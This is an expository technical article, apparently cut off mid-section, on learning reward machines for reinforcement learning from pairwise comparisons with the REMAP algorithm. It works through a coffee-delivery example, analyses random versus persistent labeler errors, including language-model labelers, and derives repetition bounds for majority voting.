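# Random and persistent labeler errors when learning reward automata from comparisons

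## How can an automaton be learned from comparisons?

A reward automaton, or reward machine, is a small finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and outputs rewards. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It suits tasks in which the right reward depends on what happened earlier. A designer can write the machine by hand, or an algorithm can infer it by questioning a labeler, a person or model with knowledge of what the task requires. One convenient method is to have the labeler compare two sequences and say which is better or that they are equally good.

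Labelers make random errors, which asking again would correct, and persistent errors, which recur whenever the same question is asked. The harm either kind does depends on how the learning algorithm uses each answer, so this section first describes how learning works when every answer is correct.

### Rewards that depend on history

In the textbook model of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this model. For example, a robot that arrives at a desk should be rewarded only if it fetched coffee on the way, but its position does not show whether it did. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, which use their states to keep track of such earlier events.

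*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a finite set of events. A transition function gives the next state for each state and event, a reward function assigns a reward to each state, and a third function translates the agent's raw observations into events. Because the rewards belong to states, this is a Moore machine. Many authors attach rewards to transitions instead, which makes a Mealy machine, but a standard conversion leads from one form to the other, so the choice matters little. Everything below uses the Moore form.

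The running example has three events: *c* (the robot fetches coffee), *d* (it reaches the desk) and *x* (it hits an obstacle). The output is 1 once the robot has fetched coffee and then brought it to the desk, provided it has never hit an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. An automaton with four states can compute this output.

| State | Output | Next state after *c* | Next state after *d* | Next state after *x* |
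|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0 | coffee | no coffee | failed |
| coffee | 0 | coffee | delivered | failed |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | failed |
| failed | 0 | failed | failed | failed |

So *cd* has output 1, and so does *dcd*, because an early visit to the desk doesn't change the output. Both *xcd* and *cdx* have output 0, because hitting an obstacle counts even after the delivery.

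Three of the four states output 0, so only the outputs that follow can distinguish them. Appending *d* to the sequence takes the coffee state to output 1, while "no coffee" and "failed" stay at 0. Appending *cd* takes "no coffee" to output 1, while "failed" stays at 0. All the algorithms below rely on distinguishing states this way.

### Three kinds of question

In a membership query, the learner asks the labeler whether a single sequence satisfies the task. For *cxd*, the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the labeler returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that the proposed automaton scores wrongly. Angluin's definition allows any such sequence, however long, and its length affects the amount of work needed to learn the automaton.

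In a comparison, the labeler sees two sequences and should compare only the outputs at the end of each, ignoring any rewards collected along the way. Given *cd* and *cx*, the labeler should answer that *cd* is better. Given *c* and *x*, the labeler should answer that they are equally good, since both have output 0. A person might well disagree, because a robot holding coffee is better placed than one that has just hit a chair, but the machine gives no reward for being better placed. The sequences *cd* and *cdd* are also equally good, since they have the same final output.

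A comparison gives less information than a membership query. For example, the answer "equally good" doesn't show whether both outputs are 0 or both are 1. The argument for using comparisons anyway is that people seem to be better at them. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies for the view that people are rather bad at membership queries, prefer to give comparisons and mislabel them less often.

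### Angluin's L*

Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to learn any finite automaton exactly. Her algorithm, L*, keeps an observation table whose rows are labeled with beginnings of sequences and whose columns are labeled with endings. Each cell holds the output for its beginning followed by its ending. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending gives them different outputs. Beginnings with the same row are provisionally treated as leading to the same state. The lecture notes *DFA learning* call the beginnings access words, because they reach a state, and the endings test words, because they test which state it is.

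The upper part of the table contains the beginnings that stand for states, and the lower part contains each of those beginnings extended by one event. The table must meet two conditions before the learner can build an automaton from it.

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some event leads to a state that the learner has not listed, and the learner moves that beginning up.
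- The table is consistent if any two beginnings in the upper part with identical rows still have identical rows after the same further event. Otherwise they cannot be the same state, and the learner adds a column that separates them.

When both hold, each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the lower part supplies the transitions. The learner submits the resulting automaton as a hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part, repairs the table and tries again.

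### REMAP: the same table with unknowns in the cells

In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2025) keep Angluin's table but drop the membership query. They first circulated their algorithm, REMAP, in 2023 and published the revised version at the verification conference CAV in 2025. Comparisons don't provide a number to write into a cell, so REMAP gives each cell its own named variable and collects facts about these unknowns.

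In the running example, the learner starts with the empty sequence ε as its only beginning and its only ending. The lower part contains *c*, *d* and *x*, so there are four sequences and four unknowns.

REMAP then sorts the sequences with randomized quicksort, using only comparisons. Quicksort picks one sequence at random, compares the others with it, and then sorts the better ones and the worse ones separately. In later rounds, the learner sorts only the new sequences and merges them into its existing list. Here all four sequences have output 0, so three comparisons are enough to establish that they are equally good.

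The next step is called unification. Whenever two sequences come out equally good, their unknowns must have the same value, so the learner puts them in one class and replaces every unknown in the class with a single representative. Here the four unknowns become one, *u*. The learner can check whether the table is closed and consistent only after this step, because until then every cell held a different name and no two rows could match. Now that every cell holds *u*, both conditions hold trivially and the hypothesis has one state.

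That state still needs an output. REMAP chooses it with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The conditions are all the facts collected so far, plus the requirement that every unknown take one of the permitted outputs, so the learner must know in advance which outputs exist (here 0 and 1). The facts so far don't restrict *u*, so the solver may return either value. Suppose it returns 0. The hypothesis is then a machine that always outputs 0, and the equivalence query returns a counterexample, say *cd*.

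At this point REMAP, unlike L*, needs the labeler to give the counterexample's correct output, in this case 1, along with the counterexample itself. The learner records that value as a constraint and adds *c* and *cd* to the upper part of the table, which brings in six new sequences: *cd*, *cc*, *cx*, *cdc*, *cdd* and *cdx*. Sorting puts *cd*, *cdc* and *cdd* in a class above all the rest, with representative *v*. Since *u* < *v* and *v* = 1, *u* must be 0.

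The table fails the consistency check because the rows of ε and *c* both contain *u*, but appending *d* leads to *u* for ε and *v* for *c*. The learner adds the ending *d* as a column, fills the new cells by more comparisons, and finds three distinct rows in the upper part, those of ε, *c* and *cd*. The resulting hypothesis has three states, corresponding to "no coffee", "coffee" and "delivered". It has no "failed" state because the row of *x* matches the row of ε in the two columns so far. In this hypothesis, hitting an obstacle therefore returns the robot to the "no coffee" state.

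A second equivalence query exposes the gap. The labeler returns *xcd*, which the hypothesis scores 1 and the task scores 0. With *x*, *xc* and *xcd* in the upper part, the rows of ε and *x* agree but those of *c* and *xc* do not, and the column that separates them is *cd*. Once the learner has filled it, the upper part contains four different rows:

| Beginning | followed by ε | followed by *d* | followed by *cd* | State |
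|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | *u* | *u* | *v* | no coffee |
| *c* | *u* | *v* | *v* | coffee |
| *cd* | *v* | *v* | *v* | delivered |
| *x* | *u* | *u* | *u* | failed |

The beginnings *xc* and *xcd* have the same row as *x*, so they add no state. This hypothesis is the correct automaton, and the third equivalence query confirms it. If the solver had returned 1 at the start, the empty sequence would have been a counterexample and the run would have needed a fourth equivalence query.

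The evidence for the failed state is thin. Only one column distinguishes "failed" from "no coffee", and the difference in that column depends entirely on whether *xcd* is as good as *cd*.

### What the proofs guarantee

When REMAP learns from comparisons and every answer is right, it provably stops and returns the smallest Moore machine that scores every sequence correctly.

The learner needs at most n + |Σ^O| − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton and |Σ^O| is the number of possible outputs. Each counterexample shows that the hypothesis has too few states, that the solver guessed the value of some class wrongly, or both. Each new hypothesis therefore has at least one more state or one more known output value than the last, and never fewer of either. The learner starts with one state and no known values and can reach at most n states and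 |Σ^O| values, so it can take at most n − 1 + |Σ^O| steps. For the coffee task the bound is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, and the run above used three queries.

The number of comparisons is O(mn² ln(mn²)). The new symbol m is the length of the longest counterexample, ln is the natural logarithm, and O(…) means that the count grows no faster than some constant times the expression in brackets. To see where this comes from, count the distinct sequences that the table can ever contain. There are at most

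(n + m(n + |Σ^O| − 1)) · (1 + |Σ^I|) · n

of them, where Σ^I is the set of events. The first factor bounds the beginnings in the upper part: at most n arise from closing the table, and each counterexample brings at most m more. The second factor adds the extensions of each beginning by one event. The last factor is there because n endings are always enough. If the two sets of symbols stay fixed, the product grows like mn², and sorting N things takes on the order of N ln N comparisons.

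With n = 4, m = 3, two outputs and three events, the formula gives an upper bound of 304 distinct sequences. The run above used 45, so the bound is loose. However, the O-notation hides the number of events, which makes the algorithm look more efficient than it is. In most reward machines, an "event" is a set of propositions that are true at the same moment (holding coffee, standing at the desk, touching an obstacle), and k propositions make 2^k possible sets. Ten propositions give 1,024 events, and the factor 1 + |Σ^I| then affects the bound more than any term shown in the formula.

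An exact equivalence query is a lot to ask of anyone. No person can look at an automaton and vouch for every sequence in an infinite set. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri therefore also prove a weaker guarantee for equivalence queries by sampling: draw sequences at random, check the hypothesis on each, and accept it if no error turns up. Suppose the final automaton should misjudge at most a fraction τ of random sequences, and a failure to achieve this should have probability at most p. Then the k-th equivalence query needs at least

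(1/τ) · (ln(1/p) + k ln 2)

sampled sequences, rounded up. The requirement grows with k because each further hypothesis is another chance to accept a bad one by luck. With τ and p both at 5%, the first query takes 74 samples and the fifth takes 130, and the five queries that the bound permits for the coffee task add up to 510. Somebody has to know the right output for every one of these. In a deployment with a human labeler those checks would be membership queries in all but name, and they would outnumber the 45 sequences in the table by more than ten to one. "Learning from comparisons" describes how REMAP fills its table. It describes the whole workload only if something other than a person can do the checking.

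### What the tests found

The authors tried REMAP on 14 tasks from two grid worlds common in reward machine research. In the four OfficeWorld tasks, an agent fetches and delivers things such as coffee and mail, or patrols a set of rooms. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, set in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, it gathers materials and makes tools in a given order while avoiding hazards. The authors ran the sampling version of REMAP 100 times on each task. They compared the learned machine with the true one on a test set of about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks and up to 24.6 million for the largest. They also trained agents on both machines and measured how much less reward the agents trained on the learned machine earned.

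REMAP recovered the right automaton every time with exact equivalence queries, as the proof guarantees. When sampling replaced the exact queries, increasing the number of samples per query brought the share of perfect automata close to 1 and the lost reward close to 0.

The coffee task shows why the samples matter. The sampler used in the experiments draws a random length, averaging five events, and then chooses each event uniformly at random. About 7% of the resulting sequences would have output 1. A check with 25 samples, one of the settings in the experiments, would include none of these sequences about 16% of the time, and the learner would stop at the one-state machine that never gives a reward. (These two percentages are calculated from the running example and are not results from the published tests.) Rarer successes would require more samples, and success under random events is very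 rare when a task has many steps in a fixed order.

With exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons closely fits the curve 0.2114 N ln N (R² = 0.993), where N is the number of distinct sequences in the final table. This gives about 1,460 comparisons at N = 1,000 and about 19,500 at N = 10,000. L* would make exactly N membership queries. Learning from comparisons therefore takes roughly one and a half to two times as many questions at these sizes, a smaller increase than one might expect given how little information each answer contains.

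The curve is an empirical fit to these experiments and is unreliable for small tables. Any method needs at least N − 1 comparisons to link N sequences, and the fitted formula falls below that minimum when N is under about 110. For the 45 sequences of the coffee task, it predicts 36 comparisons, but at least 44 are needed.

In all of these tests, the labeler was a program that ran both sequences through the true automaton, compared the outputs, and reported which was larger or that they were equal. The experiments therefore estimate the constants in a theorem about perfect labelers, but they don't test labelers that make errors.

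### The assumption underneath

Everything so far requires the labeler's answers to be consistent, in a different sense from the consistency of the table. All the answers must come from one fixed ranking of all sequences, with ties, and the true automaton must produce that same ranking.

The 45 sequences of the coffee task form 990 pairs, and REMAP sorts the sequences to avoid asking about most pairs. If *cc* is as good as ε, and ε is as good as *x*, the learner infers that *cc* is as good as *x* without asking. Unification then makes the conclusion permanent by giving the two unknowns a single representative in the table. No later step considers how many answers supported the merger or separates the two again. If answers openly contradict each other, the constraint solver has no solution. But a single wrong answer often contradicts nothing, since the learner may never ask the question that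 would have exposed it, and one false "equally good" can merge two states.

Consistent labels alone don't ensure that REMAP learns the right automaton. A labeler who overlooks every obstacle would still rank sequences consistently, but the ranking would be that of a three-state automaton with no failed state, and REMAP would learn that automaton without difficulty.

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri leave inconsistent comparisons and more realistic models of how people compare to future work. No version of REMAP that tolerates mistaken comparisons appears to have been published by October 2026. The same three researchers' *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (2024) covers a broader class of machines that includes reward machines, but it was motivated by the expense of obtaining explicit input-output examples rather than by mistaken comparisons. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues,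 extends L* with a source of preferences that changes as the questions accumulate, and it patches that source whenever the hypothesis breaks a safety rule. This can repair a wrong preference if someone has written a rule that catches it. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) infers an automaton from a fixed set of comparisons and proposes, as future work, letting the learner choose its own questions.

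Most research on noise addresses other parts of the pipeline. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with events that the agent's sensors detect incorrectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) deals with numerical rewards that fluctuate. Its baseline method samples each sequence several times and averages the rewards before inferring any structure, because a machine fitted to raw noisy data tends to grow impractically large. Chen and colleagues (2026) study wrong answers from a labeler in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. They prove that, given a perfect equivalence query, their method converges even though some membership answers are persistently wrong. Their result applies to yes/no questions about single sequences.

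Shah and colleagues come closest to tolerating errors in comparisons, with a learner that combines comparisons and membership queries. If mistakes are few, it can find and disregard sets of answers that contradict each other, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The labeler who overlooks every obstacle would never produce such a contradiction, so this method would not detect that labeler's errors.

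## When is a labeler's error random, and when is it persistent?

A labeler who overlooks every obstacle will give the same wrong answer if asked again tomorrow, but one whose finger slipped probably won't. For a single comparison, such as *cd* against *cx*, let p be the probability that the labeler gives the right answer (that *cd* is better) each time they are asked. Assume for now that there are only two possible answers and that each answer is drawn independently. As the labeler is asked more times, the most frequent answer converges to the right one if p is above 1/2 and to the wrong one if p is below 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, repetition doesn't help. With p = 0.7, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time. With p = 0.3, it is right about 22% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

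### Two definitions of a persistent error

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez use this threshold to define persistent errors. They say a question has a persistent error if its most frequent answer is wrong. A random error is then a wrong answer to a question whose most frequent answer is right. Their definition is for yes/no questions about single sequences, where a persistent error means p < 1/2.

The definition still applies to comparisons, but the threshold does not, because a comparison has three possible answers. If p is above 1/2, the right answer is still the most frequent. If p is below 1/3, it can't be, because the two wrong answers have a combined probability above 2/3, so at least one of them is above 1/3. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, the result depends on how the wrong answers split. Suppose the right answer is "better" and the labeler gives it 40% of the time. If the labeler answers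 "equally good" 35% of the time and "worse" 25%, the most frequent answer over many repetitions will be right, although most individual answers are wrong. If the split is 45% and 15%, the most frequent answer will be "equally good", which is wrong.

Under an older definition of persistent error, the labeler repeats its first answer whenever a question is asked again. The definition comes from *Exact Identification of Read-once Formulas Using Fixed Points of Amplification Functions* (Goldman, Kearns and Schapire, 1992; first presented in 1990), in which a learner tries to identify a logical formula by querying its output on chosen inputs. The first time the learner queries an input, a random draw decides whether it receives the true answer or the opposite, and every later query to that input returns the same label. Goldman, Kearns and Schapire wanted to rule out what they call the "uninteresting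 technique" of repeating a question, and to model a teacher who is simply wrong about certain inputs and won't change his mind. The restriction barely affects their own algorithms, which almost never query the same input twice when there are many variables. But an observation table can use one judgment in several cells. In the coffee table, the sequence *cd* fills three cells (ε followed by *cd*, *c* followed by *d*, and *cd* followed by ε), so a misjudgment of *cd* would count three times.

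The two definitions differ when a labeler's answers to the same question vary. Suppose a question with p = 0.9 gets a wrong answer the first time. Under the newer definition this is a random error that asking again will probably expose, whereas under the older one the wrong answer is final. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues pointed out in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997) that a learner can make wrong answers final by storing the first answer to each question and never asking again. REMAP works this way, since it never repeats a comparison. Chen and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. They define persistent errors by the most frequent answer, but their algorithm, CAPAL, stores the first answer and assumes that it is wrong with some probability η below 1/2. CAPAL's errors therefore include random ones that asking again could have exposed.

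Storing the first answer can produce fewer errors than asking repeatedly and taking the majority. Suppose there are 100 two-answer questions, and the labeler answers each of 90 correctly with probability p = 0.98 and each of the other ten with p = 0.3. A learner that keeps first answers should expect 1.8 errors among the 90 and 7 among the ten, or 8.8 in total. A learner that asks every question many times and takes the majority gets the 90 right but all ten of the others wrong. It makes more errors despite asking many more questions, because taking the majority also removes the right answers that a biased labeler gives by luck.

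### What the error attaches to

Most research on wrong answers concerns questions about single sequences, where repeating a question can only mean asking about the same sequence again. A comparison contains two sequences, so a persistent error may belong to the pair or to one of its members, and the two cases need different remedies. The four categories below arrange models that different researchers published separately, in order of how much the learner has to change before the error can average out. This division is not standard.

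| The error attaches to | Example from the coffee task | What the learner must vary |
|---|---|---|
| the asking | Shown *cd* and *cx*, the labeler presses the wrong button. | the asking |
| the pair | Seeing *cdd* next to *dcd*, the labeler calls *cdd* better, though both have output 1. | the partner sequence |
| the sequence | The camera angle hides the coffee pickup in the recording of *dcd*, so the labeler takes it for a failure. | the ending |
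| a rule | The labeler overlooks any obstacle that the robot hits before it has coffee. | the source of judgment |

Research on sorting has studied errors that are tied to a pair. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, assume that each comparison has a small probability of being wrong, independently of all other pairs, and that repeating a comparison always gives the same result. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee even a fixed chance of sorting n elements perfectly. At best, an algorithm can guarantee with high probability that every element is within on the order of log n places of its true position. Perfect sorting is possible if the errors are instead independent each time a pair is compared. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) describes a simple method, which repeats each comparison on the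 order of log n times and takes the majority result.

The reason for the impossibility also shows why the partner sequence matters. In a strict ranking, which Geissmann and colleagues assume, two neighboring elements have the same correct results against every third element. Only their own comparison tells them apart, so if it is wrong, no other comparison can correct it. The coffee task has only two outputs and many ties, which makes errors easier to correct. A sequence with output 1 and a sequence with output 0 have different correct results against every third sequence, so the learner can check a doubtful comparison by comparing both sequences with others. In the table's example, it would compare *cdd* with *cd* and *dcd* with *cd*, and find both equally good. This argument from the structure of the task is not a theorem about REMAP, and it assumes that errors in different pairs are independent.

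Comparing a misjudged sequence with new partners doesn't correct the error. If the labeler takes *dcd* for a failure and judges its partners correctly, then *dcd* comes out worse than *cd* when it should be equal, and equal to *x* when it should be better. With only two outputs, every comparison that includes *dcd* is wrong, and each new partner seems to confirm the mistake. With more outputs, some comparisons can still be right, since a sequence worth 2 that the labeler takes to be worth 1 still ranks above one worth 0. The learner can also use other sequences, because it needs to know which state the beginning *dc* reaches, and *dcd* is only one of the sequences that bear on this. Adding the ending *cd* to *dc* gives *dccd*, a different recording with a second pickup that the labeler may see clearly. The label of *dcd* stays wrong, but the learner can collect enough evidence from other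 endings to overrule it.

Adding columns also fails to correct an error that follows a rule. If the labeler overlooks obstacles that come before the coffee, then *x* followed by any ending gets the same judgment as the ending alone. For example, *xcd* looks as good as *cd*, and *xccd* as good as *ccd*. The rows of *x* and ε therefore agree in every column the learner could add, so more questions cannot separate "failed" from "no coffee". The learner needs another source of judgment, such as a simulator that logs collisions or a second labeler who does not share the habit.

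Whether an error is persistent or random depends on what the learner keeps the same between comparisons. The same wrong answer can be persistent if the learner repeats the pair, but random if it replaces one of the two items.

### Where the models came from

The easiest of these models for a learner to handle is the one in Sakakibara's *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise* (1991), where each answer is wrong with some probability, independently of earlier answers to the same question. The learner repeats each query until it can be confident of the answer, so existing algorithms can be adapted without being redesigned. Angluin and colleagues consider this model reasonable when the teacher knows the truth but the answers reach the learner through an unreliable channel.

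In the persistent noise model that Goldman and colleagues had presented a year earlier, the error is in the teacher instead. The model has one error rate for inputs whose true answer is yes and another for inputs whose true answer is no. Their algorithms work with any two rates that don't add up to 1; if they do, the answers contain no information. For example, a teacher who wrongly says yes to 30% of the failures and wrongly says no to 70% of the successes says yes 30% of the time in either case. The model covers single inputs, but it also applies to sequence-level errors in comparisons if we assume that the labeler judges each sequence separately and then compares the two judgments.

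A teacher may also answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), Angluin and Slonim modeled this by flipping a biased coin once for each input. If the coin lands heads, the teacher always answers "I don't know" to that input, and otherwise always answers it correctly. They proved that a learner whose equivalence queries are answered correctly can still identify a certain class of logical formulas efficiently, even when half the answers are missing. They extended the result to a teacher who may wrongly answer no when the correct answer is yes, but found the opposite error harder to handle.

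In the comparison setting of *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, the labeler can answer "better", "worse" or "equally good", but not "I can't tell". A person who can't tell will be tempted to choose "equally good", which replaces a missing answer with a false one. REMAP permanently merges two unknowns when it receives that answer.

Angluin and Slonim concede that a teacher whose gaps in knowledge fall uniformly at random may seem unrealistic. They write that it would be more natural for the teacher to be less certain near the border of the concept, but they found no general way to define this. Angluin and colleagues describe a 1992 attempt by Lang and Baum to train a network on handwritten digits with a query algorithm. The algorithm kept asking people about border cases, such as blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt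 failed.

Angluin and colleagues responded by dropping the random draw. In their model, an adversary chooses which inputs receive wrong answers, the answers are persistent, and the learner is allowed more time and questions as L, a bound on the amount of error, grows. That amount is the number of wrongly answered sequences plus the sum of their lengths, so a labeler who is wrong only about *xcd* has an error of 1 + 3 = 4. Finite automata remain learnable in this model, provided that equivalence queries are always answered correctly. However, the bound excludes some ordinary labelers. The labeler who overlooks obstacles before the coffee is wrong about infinitely many sequences, so no finite L covers the habit, and every further wrong answer the learner encounters adds to the amount of error.

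Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, set independent and persistent noise side by side and noticed a difference in what an algorithm can promise. Under independent noise, a learner can make its chance of failure as small as it likes by asking more. Persistent noise amounts to a single random choice, made before learning starts, of which inputs the teacher gets wrong. There is a minute chance that the choice falls on every input, in which case the learner sees the exact reverse of the truth and no algorithm can find out. Some small probability of failure is therefore unavoidable. (Jackson and colleagues also have a "pair-consistent" model, which despite its name has nothing to do with pair-level errors in comparisons. It requires only that when one example happens to contain the same input twice, both copies carry the same label.)

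### Cases that strain the division

Suppose the labeler presses the wrong button when comparing *cd* and *cx*, remembers the answer, and repeats it next time to avoid looking careless. The error began as a slip but now behaves like a persistent error of the pair. The older definition fits this case exactly. The definition by the most frequent answer fits poorly, because it assumes independent draws and the second answer is a copy of the first. Only the behavior affects the learner, so the remedy is the same as for pair-level errors, which is to compare *cd* and *cx* each with a different sequence instead of with each other. Repeating the question after the labeler has forgotten the first answer would also work.

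Errors on near ties are harder to classify. The original coffee task has no near ties because its outputs are 0 and 1, but suppose the designer adds an output of 0.9 for delivering the coffee cold. Asked to compare a hot delivery with a cold one, a labeler might say "better" 45% of the time and "equally good" 40% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions would be correct. If five percentage points moved from the first answer to the second, the most common answer would be wrong, so a small change in the labeler would turn a random error into a persistent one. A labeler might instead follow a rule of calling any two outcomes equal if they differ by 0.15 or less. This rule isn't transitive, since outputs of 1 and 0.9 count as equal, and so do 0.9 and 0.8, but 1 beats 0.8. REMAP would put all three in one class unless it happened to compare 1 with 0.8. In the sorting literature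 that Geissmann and colleagues survey, the closest match to this labeler is earlier work by Ajtai and others on algorithms for errors that occur only between elements within a fixed distance of each other.

Fatigue lowers p, the probability of a correct answer, over a session. Suppose p falls evenly from 0.9 at the start to 0.4 at the end, again with two possible answers. If the learner asks the same question five times in a row at the end, the majority answer will be wrong more often than not, and the error will look persistent. Spreading the five repeats over the session gives an average p of 0.65, and the majority of many answers collected this way will be correct. The learner therefore has to repeat the question at different times. But if the tired labeler falls back on a shortcut, such as judging by the last event alone, then *d*, *xd* and *cd* all look like deliveries, and the errors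 follow a rule until the labeler has rested.

Every definition so far assumes a right answer, but the labeler and the designer may disagree about what it is. Suppose the labeler thinks a bump after the delivery shouldn't cancel the reward, and so calls *cdx* as good as *cd*. Measured against the designer's automaton, this is a patterned bias with p close to 0. Measured against an otherwise identical automaton that stays in "delivered" after *x*, the labeler makes no mistake. We can't tell from the answers which description is correct, because they are the same under both. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues observe that persistent noise in general can be regarded as extra complexity in the target that the learner has chosen to ignore. Whether to ignore it here depends on whose wishes the reward is meant to express. The answer is an error if the labeler is only there to convey the designer's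 specification, but if the labeler is the person waiting for the coffee, the mistake is more plausibly in the designer's automaton.

Errors can persist even when many people supply the answers. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* suggests obtaining preferences from traffic footage by ranking drivers' reactions to road debris according to how often each occurs. Here, asking again means observing another driver, and p depends on the share of drivers who react well. If most of them swerve dangerously, more footage makes the wrong ranking more certain.

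When the labeler is a language model, repeating a question can be defined precisely as sending the same prompt again. Chen and colleagues count the whole prompt as the question, including the instructions, the task description and any examples. Sending the same prompt again draws another answer from the same distribution, so the most likely answer doesn't change. A new prompt about the same sequence has a different distribution and may have a different most likely answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary strings represented a number divisible by 3, and for several strings fewer than half the answers were correct. Thirty samples can't settle the close cases, since a question the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.55 would still get fewer than half correct answers about 23% of the time. Strings with far fewer than half correct answers are better evidence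 of persistent errors.

Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt. With GPT-4o, the overall error rate was 15.6% when the prompt asked for a direct answer, 6.8% when it asked the model to reason first, and about 4.5% when it added a checking step or contrasting examples. Both models are old and the questions were yes/no, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would err on comparisons. The distinction between resampling and rewording should still apply. In a comparison, the order of the two sequences is also part of the prompt, and if a model tends to favor whichever comes first, only swapping them will reveal it.

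The error rate in these tests was lowest, at 1.3%, when the model wrote a program once and that program answered every question. The program gives the same answer each time, so its errors are persistent by either definition. They are also likely to follow a rule, since a bug affects every sequence that triggers it.

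## How many repeated questions remove random errors?

Sakakibara's remedy for random errors, repeating each question until the answer is nearly certain, also works for comparisons. But it takes many more repetitions when there are ties.

### The majority vote

Suppose the labeler answers a comparison wrongly with probability η < 1/2, independently each time. The learner asks the same question r times and takes the majority answer. The vote can fail only if at least half of the answers are wrong.

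Take any particular series of r answers in which k are wrong, with k at least r/2. The probability of exactly that series is η^k · (1 − η)^(r − k). Since a wrong answer is less likely than a right one, this is largest when k is as small as possible, so it never exceeds (η(1 − η))^(r/2). There are 2^r possible series altogether, which gives

P(vote wrong) ≤ 2^r · (η(1 − η))^(r/2) = (4η(1 − η))^(r/2).

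Now 4η(1 − η) equals 1 − 4(1/2 − η)², and 1 − x is never larger than exp(−x). Substituting gives the usual form of the bound:

P(vote wrong) ≤ exp(−2r(1/2 − η)²).

Each repeat of the question multiplies the right-hand side by about 0.84 when η = 0.2 and about 0.98 when η = 0.4. The bound also holds when the labeler has three possible answers, if η is the probability of giving either wrong answer.

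### A budget for a whole run

One reliable comparison is not enough, because REMAP can be misled by a single false answer among hundreds. The union bound deals with this. It says that the probability of at least one failure among several is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are related. If the learner makes M comparisons and each vote fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any vote fails is at most δ. Setting the majority-vote bound equal to δ/M and solving for r gives

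r = ln(M/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²),

rounded up.

The sum remains valid even though REMAP chooses its comparisons based on earlier answers. With quicksort's random choices fixed, the run is identical to one with a perfect labeler until the first wrong vote. The first wrong vote must therefore fall on a comparison that the perfect run would also have made, so the sum only has to cover those comparisons. If no vote is wrong, the guarantee for perfect labelers applies, and REMAP returns the smallest correct automaton with probability at least 1 − δ. This conclusion combines two proven results. It still assumes that the answers to equivalence queries are right, including the output that comes with each counterexample.

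For a table of N = 500 sequences, the curve fitted in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* predicts about 657 comparisons. If the learner asked each one once, a labeler with η = 0.2 would get about 131 wrong. Under the formula, reducing the chance of any wrong vote to δ = 0.05 requires r = 53, or about 35,000 answers. With η = 0.4, it requires r = 475, or about 312,000 answers. At five seconds per answer, the labeler would need 48 hours of uninterrupted work in the first case and 433 in the second.

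The bound is loose, as a calculation with exact binomial probabilities shows. (The entries for early stopping are upper bounds on the average, and the method is explained below.)

| Method | Askings per comparison, η = 0.2 | Total answers | Askings per comparison, η = 0.4 | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, formula | 53 | 34,821 | 475 | 312,075 |
| Majority vote, exact binomial | 33 | 21,681 | 351 | 230,607 |
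| Early stopping, average | about 12 | about 7,700 | 120 | about 79,000 |

So the formula requires 61% more answers than necessary at η = 0.2 and 35% more at η = 0.4. Asking each question 53 times at η = 0.2, as the formula requires, lowers the true chance that any of the 657 votes goes wrong to about 0.03%, far below the intended 5%. The union bound accounts for almost none of this gap. It adds up 657 chances of δ/657 to get 5%, while the true chance of at least one failure is 4.9% if the votes fail independently.

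The error rate affects the number of askings per comparison far more than the size of the table does. Moving η from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the gap between η and 1/2 to a third of its size and multiplies the askings by nine. At η = 0.49, each comparison would need more than 47,000 askings. A table of 10,000 sequences needs about thirty times as many comparisons as one of 500, but M appears only inside a logarithm, so the askings per comparison at η = 0.2 rise only from 53 to 72. The learner has to fix r before the number of comparisons is known, but even a large overestimate of M adds few askings per comparison.

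A person who checks sampled sequences for the equivalence queries can also be wrong, which gives the learner a false counterexample. The coffee task may require 510 of these checks. If the person errs on 20% of them, it takes 52 repetitions of each check to get all 510 majority votes right with probability 95%. That adds 26,520 answers for an automaton with only four states.

### Stopping early

A fixed r wastes questions on comparisons that are already settled. If the first nine answers all agree, the next 24 are unlikely to change the result. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* gives a rule, with a proof, for stopping sooner when the two items are unequal and there are two possible answers. The learner starts with even odds on which item is better and updates them after each answer. When η = 0.2, an answer in favor of an item multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an answer against it divides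 them by 4. The odds therefore depend only on how far one answer leads the other.

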